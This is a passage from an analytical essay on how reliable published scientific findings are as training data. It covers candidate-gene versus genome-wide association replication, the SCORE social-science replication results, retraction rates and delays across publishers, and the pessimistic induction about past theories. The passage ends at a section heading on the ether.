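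Small studies of tiny effects can still produce significant results, because 5% of tests are significant at the ordinary threshold even when there is no effect. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests of this kind has a 64% chance of at least one significant result ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Candidate-gene researchers could vary the gene, the variant, the definition of depression and the kind of stress, and report the combination that gave a significant result. In the same review, 96% of new findings were significant, but only 27% of attempts to replicate them were.

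Follow-up studies often failed to settle whether a reported association was real because they didn't test the same thing as the original study. For example, teams studying schizophrenia and the gene DTNBP1 tested different variants, so it was unclear whether they had confirmed one another's results. Two US research institutes convened a working group on this problem, and the group published its conclusions in 2007 in *What constitutes replication of a genotype–phenotype association*.

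Combining the studies didn't solve the problem either. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2013 review, reports that researchers had tested almost 200 genes for links to depression. Meta-analyses had covered 26 of those genes and found a significant association for seven.

In 2019 researchers published a much larger test. They identified the 18 genes that had featured in at least ten studies of depression between 1991 and 2016. In 16 of these genes, previous research had focused mostly on one variant. The researchers tested these 16 variants in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, using eight measures of depression and five measures of adversity, such as childhood abuse. They registered the analysis in advance and set a fairly lenient significance threshold, which corrected for testing 16 variants but not for testing each one in many ways.

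Only one variant passed on any measure of depression. Each copy was associated with symptom scores about 1.7% lower, and one such result among more than 100 tests isn't surprising. None of the 512 tests for an interaction with adversity passed. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. One gene, DRD2, passed a stricter test that combined all its variants, but in only one of the two datasets.

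In a simulation, the researchers found that their samples would almost certainly have revealed effects large enough for smaller studies to detect, even if half of the diagnoses had been assigned at random. They were testing an objection from defenders of candidate genes, who had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. The same data showed a strong effect of childhood trauma, which raised the odds of depression by 66%.

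A significant meta-analysis doesn't make a gene association safe for curators to rely on. Of the seven genes with significant meta-analyses, five were in the 2019 test, and the best-known variant failed in all five. When small studies exaggerate an effect, a meta-analysis of them does too, especially if researchers didn't publish the studies that found nothing.

Claims about candidate genes still appear in the literature. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 systematic review, discusses reports that single variants change how exercise affects depression. According to the review, a single variant is statistically unlikely to reliably have a large effect of this kind. A curator who sorted papers by date would still find this older type of claim among the newest papers.

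### Five in 100 million

Cheaper technology later allowed geneticists to test the whole genome at once. A *genome-wide association study* compares millions of variants without choosing any gene in advance. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so the tests amount to about a million independent ones. With the ordinary 5% threshold, a million tests would produce about 50,000 false associations even if no variant had any effect. Geneticists therefore divide 5% by a million:

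$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} = 5 \times 10^{-8}$$

At this threshold of 5 in 100 million, a study in which no variant had an effect would have about a 5% chance of producing at least one false association.

To pass, an estimated effect must be about 5.5 standard errors from zero, instead of about 2. Small studies almost never find real effects that strong, so the threshold forced geneticists to pool their data. The 2018 depression study had 135,458 people with depression and 344,901 without. (A simple formula links the threshold, the chance of detecting a real effect and the prior odds to the share of findings that are true.)

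The threshold protects only against chance, and genetics has systematic errors just as physics does. If people with a disease more often have ancestors from one region, every variant more common in that region will seem associated with the disease. Researchers correct for ancestry and usually also try to replicate an association in a second group of people.

### How often genome-wide associations replicate

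One of the clearest tests compared pairs of studies for nine traits. Of the 6,289 variants that passed the threshold in the earlier studies, 5,343 (85%) passed it again, with an effect in the same direction, in later studies of the UK Biobank, a database of about 500,000 people. This test is much stricter than those in medicine or cancer biology, where a replication usually only has to pass the 5% threshold.

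The replication rate was 95% for traits measured on a scale, such as blood pressure, but 58% for diseases such as asthma. Some real disease associations probably failed to replicate, because medical records are imprecise about who has a disease and a sample contains fewer people with a given disease than people whose blood pressure can be measured. Even the disease associations that did replicate were on average 18% weaker the second time. These nine traits may replicate better than most, because each needed more than 50 significant variants to be included.

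Other comparisons found lower replication rates. *LabWAS* used hospital records to test 1,313 known genetic associations with blood tests and other laboratory measurements, and replicated 982 (75%). Most failures seemed to be due to too little data, and associations that several papers had reported replicated more often. According to *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets*, later studies replicate only 40% of reported associations at the genome-wide threshold.

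Low rates like this don't necessarily mean the associations are false. *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (Palmer and Pe'er, 2017) examined studies of measured traits in which researchers had tried to replicate their own findings. In the 100 papers with enough information, 793 of 1,652 associations (48%) replicated at the 5% threshold, compared with the 1,498 (91%) expected from the reported effects.

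The main reason for the gap is the *winner's curse*. Suppose a variant's true effect and the study's standard error are both 1. A positive estimate is significant only if it is about 2 or more, so it must be at least about twice the true effect. A second study that bases its sample size on this estimate will be too small to detect the true effect reliably. The exaggeration is worst for results that barely reach significance, which helps to explain why effects in cancer biology shrank so much.

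Palmer and Pe'er corrected each estimate for the winner's curse and calculated how many associations should replicate if all of them were real. For the 39 papers that used people of similar ancestry in both stages and reported sample sizes properly, they predicted that 458 of 707 associations would replicate, and 457 (65%) did. The 250 failures are about what one would expect if the associations were real but the samples were too small to replicate them all.

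This agreement is impressive, but the 39 papers are only 12% of the 332 the search found, they used different thresholds for discovery, and the same teams carried out both stages. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies* that the winner's curse is often not enough to explain failed replications, and that differences between the studies also matter.

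### The same disease under two standards

The researchers who tested the depression genes in 2019 also compared the two kinds of study directly. They took the 16 strongest associations from the genome-wide study of depression and checked in the UK Biobank whether those variants were associated with ever having had depression, using the same threshold as for the 16 candidate variants. Three of the 16 genome-wide variants passed, and none of the candidates did.

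Three out of 16 is 19%, lower than the success rate in the cancer project. But the genome-wide study had reported tiny effects, and for effects that small the researchers expected two to seven successes. The candidate-gene studies had reported effects so large that nearly all of them should have replicated. A replication rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what rate to expect if the original findings were correct.

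The disease and the species were the same, so neither can explain why one set of claims collapsed and the other didn't. Journal prestige can't explain it either. Nature-family journals published 35 of the 53 papers in the cancer project, and one of those journals, *Nature Genetics*, published 26 of the 100 papers that Palmer and Pe'er analysed. Geneticists changed their sample sizes, their threshold, and their habit of checking a result in other people before publishing it. These changes happened at about the same time, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

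Cancer biologists can't simply copy this approach. Geneticists can test a million variants in the same blood sample and reuse the data for every disease, whereas a mouse experiment tests one idea. The median sample size in the original cancer experiments was eight, and a stricter threshold without larger samples would remove most of the real effects along with the false ones. Repeating an experiment in several laboratories is more practical, but the Brazilian project showed that even simple experiments can be difficult to repeat.

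### Stable associations and their limits

An association can replicate every time without being causal. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant that has no effect may be associated with heart disease because it is usually inherited with a nearby variant that does affect risk. It would then be true that people with the first variant have heart disease slightly more often, but false that this variant causes it. More data from the same population would make the association more certain but might never reveal that the causal claim is wrong.

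The first statement can also be false in other populations, where the two neighbouring variants may not be inherited together. In the papers that Palmer and Pe'er studied, about 88% of the people in the discovery samples had European ancestry. When researchers looked for the associations in people from another continent, those that should have been easiest to replicate did so less often than predicted.

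The US project All of Us recruits people from groups that earlier research neglected. In *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program*, Bick, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) tested known associations in 245,388 participants, separately for each ancestry. They report replication rates for associations that had at least an 80% chance of replicating if they were real.

| Ancestry | Associations that replicated |
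|---|---|
| European | 1,064 of 1,421 (75%) |
| African | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| East Asian | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Latino or mixed American | 13 of 13 (100%) |
| South Asian | 1 of 1 (100%) |

The rate for people of European ancestry is close to the 80% or more expected if every association were real. The other rows mostly reflect how few associations researchers have been able to test. The rate for East Asian ancestry is based on 15 associations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 73%.

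Some gene associations differ between populations. Bick and colleagues describe a variant near an immune gene that is associated with type 1 diabetes across ancestries, but with coeliac disease only in people of European ancestry. Even within one country, the people in a database may not represent the public. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication*, a study from March 2026, examines this problem in a database of hospital patients.

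A curator can deal with most of this by recording the population, sample size and estimated effect with each association, and by leaving out the word "causes". The resulting fact is narrow, like an instrument reading. A predictor could still use it as evidence about causes, but it would have to infer them from other data, such as experiments that change the gene. Those experiments are the kind of laboratory work that has proved hard to repeat.

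## Psychology, economics and the other social sciences

The cancer and Brazilian projects each repeated about 50 experiments. Social scientists have since tested research in their own fields on a much larger scale, in a programme called SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding it in 2019 in the hope of giving scientific claims something like a credit score, as Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times. SCORE's 865 researchers collected claims from 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018, in fields ranging from psychology and economics to criminology, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). (They also tested whether people and AI systems could predict which claims would replicate.)

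### Repeating 274 claims

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. All the claims were positive results, meaning that the original papers reported an effect or a relationship. The replication teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The median power was 99.6%, so a typical replication was almost certain to give a significant result if the effect was as large as originally reported.

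Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated, meaning they gave a statistically significant result in the original pattern. The rate was 49.3% (80.8 of 164) when each paper was weighted equally, so that a paper with three of its four tested claims replicated counted as 0.75. The first rate is higher because it gives more weight to papers with many tested claims, and those papers did better.

The effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 to 0.10. If two normally distributed traits have a correlation of 0.25, about 58% of the people who are above average in one are also above average in the other. At 0.10 it's 53%, barely more than the 50% expected for unrelated traits.

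Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, with psychology at 49% and political science at 52%, according to Saunders in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*. He warns against taking the ranking seriously, because some fields had only 13 to 15 replicated papers. With 14 papers, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from 23% to 77%.

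Earlier projects were smaller and got similarly mixed results. A 2015 psychology project replicated 35 of 97 significant findings (36%). A 2016 project replicated 11 of 18 economics experiments (61%), and a 2018 project replicated 13 of 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (62%). As in cancer biology, each project tested a fixed list of findings once, so these rates aren't hazard rates.

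### One replication, several verdicts

Tyner and colleagues also judged their replications by 13 criteria, and the success rate on the same data ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion.

Suppose a psychologist surveys 100 students and finds that those who sleep longer are more patient, with a correlation of 0.25. Another team surveys 900 students and finds a correlation of 0.10. The table applies five criteria of the kind replication researchers use.

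| Criterion for success | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| New result significant, in the same direction | 0.3% chance of a result this strong if there is no relationship | Success |
| New correlation inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 0.10 is between 0.06 and 0.43 | Success |
| Original correlation inside the new 95% confidence interval | 0.25 is not between 0.03 and 0.16 | Failure |
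| New correlation at least as large as the original | 0.10 is less than 0.25 | Failure |
| New result contradicts a reasonable sceptic | 0.10 is between −0.24 and 0.24 | Failure |

*A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies* (2018) proposes the last criterion. It uses a hypothetical sceptic who expects a correlation near zero, with just enough confidence to find the original study unconvincing. In the example, this sceptic is 95% sure that the correlation lies between −0.24 and 0.24. The replication succeeds only if its result conflicts with that expectation, and a correlation of 0.10 doesn't. Both studies must also be statistically significant, but that isn't enough for success by this criterion.

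Whether a replication succeeds also depends on the size of the new study. If the second team had surveyed 300 students and found the same correlation of 0.10, the result would not have been significant, and the replication would have failed the first criterion as well.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens objects to reporting so many criteria. In *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (2026), he argues that they measure different things, so taking their median (49.3%) makes no sense. He would report only whether the new data support the same claim by the same statistical rule and whether the effect is of similar size.

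These two questions match two statements a curator might want to record. The second survey supports "Students who sleep longer tend to be more patient" but contradicts "The correlation between sleep and patience is 0.25". Once a curator has decided on the wording, they therefore have much less freedom in choosing the criterion.

### Checking the original data

Some results fail when researchers reanalyze the original data. SCORE's researchers call a result *reproducible* if the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer, *robust* if other reasonable analyses of those data support it, and *replicable* if new data support it.

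Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers. Data were available for only 144 (24%), and the team rebuilt the data for another 38 from public sources. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, gave the data from each of 100 studies to at least five analysts and let them choose how to test one claim.

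*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026) examined 110 papers from 2022 and 2023. They came from 12 leading journals that require authors to share their data and code, so the results are probably better than they would be for an average journal.

| Project | Data | Analysis | What held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miske and colleagues | Same | Same | 76.6 of 143 papers precisely (53.6%), 105 at least approximately (73.5%) |
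| Brodeur | Same | Same | About 85% of 110 papers |
| Aczel and colleagues | Same | Different | 371 of 504 reanalyses reached the same conclusion (74%) |
| Brodeur | Same | Different | 72% of 2,695 significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction |
| Tyner and colleagues | New | Same | 80.8 of 164 papers (49.3%) |

"Approximately" means within 15% of the original numbers, with a slightly different rule for significance levels.

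Saunders calls the difference between 53.6% and 85% a huge jump, and suggests that newer papers are more reproducible. Much of the difference is explained by whether authors shared their data and code. SCORE's researchers precisely reproduced 77% of the papers whose authors had provided both, but only 11% of those for which they had to rebuild the data. Some of those failures probably came from wrong guesses about how the authors had prepared the data, rather than from errors in the published numbers.

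Code that runs can still contain mistakes. Brodeur reports coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, including large numbers of duplicated observations and a main variable mislabelled throughout. The true share is probably higher, because many authors shared only cleaned data, which would hide any mistakes made during cleaning. Many of the errors found didn't affect the conclusions.

The 74% for robustness is the share of individual reanalyses that agreed with the original conclusion. Another 122 reanalyses (24%) found no effect or were inconclusive, and 11 (2%) found the opposite effect. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the 100 claims. Claims from experiments were more robust than claims from observational data, perhaps because experiments leave analysts fewer choices. Analysts who rated their own statistical skills highly were no more likely to agree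 with the original. The team excluded papers whose original analysis it couldn't reproduce, so published claims in general may be less robust than those it tested.

The effect was within 0.2 standard deviations of the original in 224 of 396 reanalyses (57%). Zimmer's article mistakenly gives 57% as the share of studies in which all five teams got roughly the same result as the original, which happened in 22 of 95 studies (23%).

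A result that passes one of these checks may well fail another. The Center for Open Science reported that the three measures were only modestly correlated. Economics was among the best fields for reproducibility but had the lowest replication rate. Shared data and working code can therefore confirm only that an analysis of those data produces the reported number, not that the same relationship exists among other people.

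### What a failed replication shows

Researchers whose findings fail to replicate often respond that the new study involved different people or circumstances. This can be true. A survey of voters in 2010 may have been accurate even if voters in 2020 answer differently. Tyner and colleagues accept that unnoticed differences between studies could explain some of their failures to replicate findings.

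Lakens replies that nobody can repeat an experiment exactly, so a replication should test whether a claim still holds under changes that the original researchers treated as unimportant. If it doesn't, the claim was too broad. Claims about compression stockings were too broad in the same way, since the stockings seemed to work in surgical patients but not in stroke patients. As with gene associations, a curator can keep such a finding by recording the population it came from.

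Changed circumstances also don't easily explain why effects shrank so much overall, since a new setting could strengthen an effect as well as weaken it. The effects may have shrunk because the original researchers had published the studies in which the setting, or chance, favoured the effect.

A related objection is that SCORE tested only positive results, which the winner's curse tends to exaggerate. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (Vu, 2022) gives an example in which a drug has a true effect of 2.5 and each study has a standard error of 1. The significant estimates average 2.99. If replicators choose samples large enough to detect the published estimate with 90% power, only 77% of their studies succeed, even though the drug works and nobody made a mistake.

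Vu then used only the original studies to predict the replication rates in two earlier projects. He predicted 60% for experimental economics, where the actual rate was 61%, and 54% for psychology, where it was 36%. The winner's curse and related problems with planning sample sizes could therefore account for all of the shortfall in economics, but not in psychology. Real differences between the studies, or researchers trying several analyses until one was significant, might explain the rest.

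His model has a surprising consequence. Many people blame low replication rates on journals that reject studies without significant results. But the replication rate counts only significant findings, so in the model it stays at 77% whether journals publish all the other studies or none of them. A low rate is therefore not good evidence of this kind of bias. (Vu acknowledges that the bias could still lower the rate indirectly, by tempting researchers to manipulate their analyses.)

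A rate based only on tests of positive results is still useful to a curator, because papers' main claims are mostly positive findings, and a curator who extracts them would collect a similarly biased sample. The rate shouldn't be applied to findings of no effect, which may be more stable. In Brodeur's project, 89% of 1,594 estimates that were originally not significant remained not significant.

A single replication can be wrong, and even a successful one can mislead, as Rubin notes in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, quoting Tyner and colleagues. If the original study and the replication use the same faulty questionnaire, they may find the same result and misinterpret it in the same way. The laboratories that agreed on a wrong value for the speed of light had a similar problem.

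Transparent Replications' *Three Surprises From Attempting To Replicate Recent Studies in Top Psychology Journals* reports that 10 of 12 randomly chosen studies (83%) mostly or completely replicated. With so few studies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 98%. Seven of the 12 papers overstated the importance of their findings, for example by generalising too far or neglecting other explanations. A curator who copied those papers' conclusions could record a false statement about a real effect.

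Rubin also questions whether 55% is low, since nobody knows what the rate should be. Researchers exploring new ideas should expect more failures than researchers confirming old ones, and a field in which everything replicates may be too cautious. This is a fair defence of social scientists, but it doesn't make their findings safer as training data, because a result can be worth publishing as a lead and still be too uncertain to label as true.

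### How many of the claims are false

Two simple scenarios show why a replication rate of 49% doesn't imply that 51% of the claims are false.

If every effect were real but only 40% as large as the original paper reported, roughly the shrinkage seen in the median correlation, fewer than half of the claims would replicate. This is because a replication with 99.6% power to detect the reported effect has only about a 45% chance of detecting one that small.

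In the other scenario, every effect is either exactly as large as reported or doesn't exist. Nearly all of the real effects would replicate, and about 2.5% of the nonexistent ones would reach significance in the right direction by chance. If $s$ is the share of real effects, then

$$0.996\,s + 0.025\,(1-s) = 0.493, \qquad s \approx 0.48.$$

This would mean that about 52% of the claims are false. Both scenarios produce a replication rate close to the one SCORE observed, and the truth is probably a mixture of the two. The share of nonexistent effects could also lie outside this range. It would be higher if some replications repeated the original studies' errors.

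The answer also depends on how the claims are worded. In the first scenario, every claim that "A is related to B" is true, but any that also gives the original correlation is false.

The 49% also applies only to individual findings from quantitative papers, which SCORE could include whether or not other research supported them. Saunders notes that SCORE sampled by journal, so a small journal counted as much as a large one. Textbook claims often rest on many studies by different teams, so their error rate should be lower, but SCORE didn't measure it. Even a large number of supporting studies doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, as the research on the serotonin gene and depression showed.

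## Retracted papers in all fields

SCORE needed hundreds of researchers to check a sample of social science papers, but finding out whether a journal has retracted a paper takes seconds, because the records are public. Deleting retracted papers from a training set is therefore easy and worth doing, but it would remove only a small share of the false findings, because journals rarely retract a paper just for reaching a wrong conclusion.

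### How many papers journals retract

The organisation Retraction Watch started the most comprehensive public database of retractions. In February 2026 the database contained more than 63,000 retracted articles, according to the TUHH University Library (2026). But some entries are corrections, warnings or papers that journals later reinstated, as Bradford notes in *Rising Retraction Rates*.

*Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by the end of 2025, journals had retracted over 49,000 of nearly 42 million articles published from 2000 to 2024, or 11.8 per 10,000. The oldest papers had been out for 25 years, but the newest for only about one. The rate was 3.5 per 10,000 in physics, 14.7 in the clinical and life sciences, and 34.0 in electrical engineering and computer science.

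Retraction rates can be far higher in small subjects. In human-computer interaction, journals have retracted 2,210 papers, or 899 per 10,000. They have retracted 1,626 (47%) of the 3,445 papers published on the subject in 2022. Almost all of the subject's retractions (2,070 of 2,210) involved fake peer review, in which the supposedly independent experts who approve a paper are invented or colluding with its authors.

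### Why recent years look better

Journals issued over 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, over 10,000 in 2024 and over 9,000 in 2025. The 2023 peak came mostly from one clean-up, in which the publisher Wiley retracted about 11,000 papers after buying another publisher, Hindawi. The 2025 total was also incomplete when Retraction Watch (2026) described these figures to the US Congress. The decline therefore doesn't show that papers are becoming more reliable.

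Counting by year of publication avoids the first problem but not the second. Journals have so far retracted 42.6 of every 10,000 papers from 2022 and fewer from each later year, but they have had less time to investigate the later papers. Sebo's *Retracted publications in medical journals* found a median delay of four years between publication and retraction in 131 leading medical journals. A quarter of the retractions took ten years or more, and the slowest took 54 years.

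For this reason, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, stopped their analysis at papers from 2021. They counted about 31,000 retractions among 107 million works published since 1992. The retraction rate doubled every 5.6 years and reached 0.12% for works from 2021. (The average found by Zhou and colleagues is also 0.12%, but this is a coincidence, because it covers 25 years of papers in a smaller database.)

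The median delay before retraction fell from about 21 years for papers published in 1992 to about two years for papers from the last decade. Venturini and colleagues take this as a sign of faster detection, but part of the fall is unavoidable because a paper from 2015 can't yet have a delay of 21 years. The recent medians leave out retractions that haven't happened yet, and even the retraction rate for 2021 will probably rise.

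### A measure of policing

A rising retraction rate could mean that there are more bad papers or that more people are looking for them, and Venturini and colleagues can't separate the two. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, told Bradford that the situation resembles cancer screening, where a disease seems rare until doctors start testing for it.

Differences between publishers suggest that the amount of testing matters a lot. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analyses 46,087 retractions since 1997. Six of the ten are shown here.

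| Publisher | Publications | Retractions | Per 10,000 research papers | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 15.7 million | 6,520 | 4.0 | 558 days |
| ACM | 0.63 million | 354 | 5.7 | 189 days |
| Springer Nature | 8.0 million | 7,534 | 9.1 | 643 days |
| IEEE | 5.7 million | 10,094 | 17.7 | 41 days |
| PLoS | 0.40 million | 1,080 | 26.8 | 1,568 days |
| Hindawi | 0.36 million | 11,486 | 320.0 | 480 days |

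Hindawi's retraction rate is 80 times Elsevier's, but its papers are probably not wrong 80 times as often. If they were, at most 1.25% of Elsevier's papers could be wrong, which is hard to reconcile with any of the replication projects. Hindawi did publish thousands of papers from *paper mills*, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated studies, but its rate is so high partly because its new owner investigated those papers in bulk.

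Of the 354 retractions by ACM, a society of computer scientists, 347 (98%) came from two conference proceedings that it retracted in one quarter of 2021 because of compromised peer review. The other seven amount to about 0.1 per 10,000 publications. The database lists no ACM retractions for plagiarism or misconduct, although IEEE, an engineering society that publishes in similar fields, has retracted thousands of papers for misconduct. ACM calls its threshold for retraction "extremely high", and Oppenlaender considers this the most likely reason for the difference.

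The number of papers a journal retracts can also change suddenly. *Heliyon*, which belongs to Elsevier, retracted 620 articles in 2025, up from 24 in 2024, according to RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*. The quality of its papers can't have changed that much in a year. In cardiac stem cell research, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues report that fraud is well known but the expected wave of retractions hasn't happened.

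A few people can also largely determine a field's retraction rate. Sebo counted 382 retractions among 54,321 papers in leading anaesthesiology journals (7.0 per 1,000), compared with 20 among 35,646 in paediatrics (0.6 per 1,000). All 11 authors with at least 20 retractions in the sample were anaesthetists. A curator who distrusted research on anaesthetics because of this rate would mostly be reacting to those 11 people.

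### Reasons and delays

Most retractions involve misconduct. The estimated share was 60% in the Retraction Watch data that Bradford reported in April 2026, 67% (542 of 811) in the medical journals Sebo studied, and over 80% according to Zhou and colleagues. Honest error is much less common, accounting for 39 of 181 retractions (22%) in *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* and 15 of 582 (3%) in *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*.

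Error used to be a more common reason for retraction. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* cites a study of retracted medical articles from 1982 to 2002 that attributed 62% of the retractions to error and 27% to misconduct. Paper mills explain some of the change. Bradford reports that they produced 6,330 of the 28,624 health and life science papers retracted from 2016 to 2025 (22%).

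"Misconduct" includes many things that don't make a finding false. Sebo's definition covers plagiarism, forged authorship and missing ethics approval as well as invented data. The Latin American study recorded 124 reasons for retractions for misconduct. Of these, 65% were ethical or legal problems (41), duplicate publication (22) or plagiarism (17), and 20% were fabrication or falsification (25). Even a fake peer review shows only that nobody checked the conclusion properly, not that it is wrong. A curator can reasonably delete the claims in retracted papers but shouldn't label them false.

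Retractions for misconduct also tend to take longer than retractions for error. For papers on tumours of the brain and nervous system, the median delay was 849 days for misconduct and 212 days for error. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reported a smaller difference, 18 months for misconduct and 13 for data errors, but 31% of all the retractions took more than three years. The difference may arise because authors who notice their own mistake can report it, while accusations of misconduct usually require an investigation.

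Sometimes the retraction is the mistake. The records of the ten publishers include 98 reinstated papers, 86 of them from Elsevier.

### Why most false findings stay in print

About half of the 164 social science papers that SCORE tested failed to replicate. At the average rate for all fields, journals would have retracted 0.2 of them.

The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines most large publishers follow, recommends retraction when there is misconduct or "clear evidence that the findings are unreliable". A single failed replication rarely meets that standard, because the new study may be the one at fault. Even when later research shows that a finding was wrong, an honest paper is still an accurate account of what its authors did and saw. Physicists don't need to retract a 1935 measurement of the speed of light just because they now have a better one.

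Mark Hanson, an immunologist who also studies scientific publishing, told Bradford that researchers move on from bad studies, so retractions don't do much. This may be true for specialists, who know which results their colleagues have stopped believing, but a curator from outside the field sees only a paper with no warning on it.

Retractions appear to miss most misconduct. Venturini and colleagues cite surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to serious misconduct, and think this is probably an underestimate. The 2% is a share of scientists rather than papers, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.12%, but it suggests that many cases never lead to a retraction.

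### What a filter would remove

Research on non-coding RNA offers a way to estimate how much filtering would help. Paper mills have produced many papers about these RNA molecules, which don't carry instructions for making proteins. About 164,000 of the 42 million articles that Zhou and colleagues examined (0.39%) are on this subject. Readers have raised concerns about over 9,000 of these papers on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, and journals have retracted about 3,000.

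The estimate assumes that each paper contributes one claim to the training set, that all 3,000 retracted papers are among the 9,000 flagged ones, and that every flagged paper makes a false claim. The share of false claims among the other 155,000 papers is unknown, so the table gives results for four possible values.

| False claims among unflagged papers | All false claims | Share of false claims removed | Error rate before and after |
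|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,000 | 33% | 5.5% → 3.7% |
| 10% | 24,500 | 12% | 14.9% → 13.4% |
| 20% | 40,000 | 7.5% | 24.4% → 23.0% |
| 40% | 71,000 | 4.2% | 43.3% → 42.2% |

The first row is realistic only if honest researchers never get anything wrong. In the cancer biology project, which examined papers from leading journals in a neighbouring field, a rough calculation suggested that about 42% of the tested effects didn't exist. One of the lower rows is therefore more likely, so the filter would remove perhaps 4% to 12% of the false claims and lower the error rate by one or two percentage points.

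The assumption about flagged papers has only a small effect on the result. If only half of the 6,000 flagged papers still in print were wrong, the share removed in the third row would rise from 7.5% to 8.1%. If some retracted papers were right, that share would fall.

Non-coding RNA is also a favourable case, because its retraction rate is about 17 times the average. For any set of papers, the share of false ones that the filter removes can't be larger than the share retracted divided by the share that are false. If 10% of all papers are false, this gives

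$$\frac{0.12\%}{10\%} = 1.2\%.$$

If half of them are false, the filter removes at most 0.24%.

A curator could remove more false claims by acting before the journals do. Deleting every flagged paper on non-coding RNA would remove 9,000 of the 40,000 false claims in the third row (22.5%). In practice, some flags are mistaken, so the curator would also lose some true claims. Decisions by companies that index journals are another early sign. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal withdrew these papers in October 2026 while investigating suspected paper mill activity. Clarivate had dropped the journal from its Web of Science index 17 months earlier, in May 2025.

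Filtering out retracted papers is still sensible because it would remove few good papers by mistake. When Sebo checked 99 records of retracted papers by hand, only two were not real retractions. But the curator has to repeat the check regularly. If the median delay is four years, as in the medical journals, half of the papers that journals will eventually retract have not yet been retracted four years after publication.

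### Claims that outlive their papers

Deleting a retracted paper leaves in place everything that other people wrote based on it. Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, describes a trial of omega-3 supplements for chronic lung disease, which its journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Eleven years later, more than 100 papers, reviews, textbooks and other works were still citing it favourably, and almost none mentioned the retraction. Thousands more articles cited those works. Oppenlaender notes that other researchers have found retracted studies in policy documents too.

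A curator who had deleted the omega-3 trial in 2008 could therefore have reintroduced its claim by including a review published in 2015. The filter wouldn't catch the review, because the review isn't retracted. The curator would have to trace the claim to the studies behind it and check each one. If a review combined 20 trials and a journal later retracted one of them, the sensible response is to recalculate the result without that trial. This can make a real difference, as it did in the reviews on pregnancy and childbirth.

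In the Scientist AI design, the original paper, the retraction notice and each later citation can all enter the data as communication acts, but the curator also has to record the links between them. Without those links, the model could treat a hundred papers that repeat one falsified trial as a hundred independent reports.

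## Scientific theories and the argument from past failures

Journals don't retract a paper when a later theory replaces the one it describes. Augustin Fresnel's early nineteenth-century papers on light carry no warning, although he was wrong about what light is. A curator who takes statements from textbooks therefore needs to know how often scientific theories fail. The Scientist AI design accepts theories only as hypotheses. But Bengio and colleagues count "the Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and that statement was once part of a disputed theory.

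Philosophers have studied this question mainly in the debate about *scientific realism*, the view that successful scientific theories are probably at least approximately true. The best-known argument for realism is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. The best-known argument against it is that many successful theories have turned out to be false.

### The pessimistic induction

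Philosophers call the argument against realism the *pessimistic induction*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most successful theories of the past were false about what the world contains.
2. Today's theories are successful in the same way, and nothing important sets them apart.
3. Today's theories are therefore probably false as well.

The usual evidence for the first premise comes from Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He counted a theory as successful if it explained a wide range of things and made predictions that came true. He listed 12 theories that he thought had met this standard but turned out to be wrong. One held that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston, and another that heat is a fluid called caloric. He wrote that for every successful theory whose central entities we still believe in, one could find "half a dozen" whose entities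 we don't. If the same ratio held today, a successful theory would have a 1 in 7 chance (14%) of being right about what exists.

Laudan's ratio was a guess, which he introduced with "I daresay". He mainly wanted to show that success is not a good reason to believe a theory is approximately true, rather than to predict the fate of current theories. Philosophers still disagree about whether he meant to go further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. One good example is enough to show that success doesn't guarantee truth, but estimating how often successful theories are false requires a representative sample.

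Some of Laudan's examples are also poor comparisons. Doctors who blamed illness on an imbalance of four bodily fluids had far less evidence than modern medicine has. Later lists are harder to dismiss. One includes Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom, which correctly predicted the wavelengths of light that ionised helium emits, even though electrons don't circle the nucleus in the orbits he described.

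### What survived of the ether

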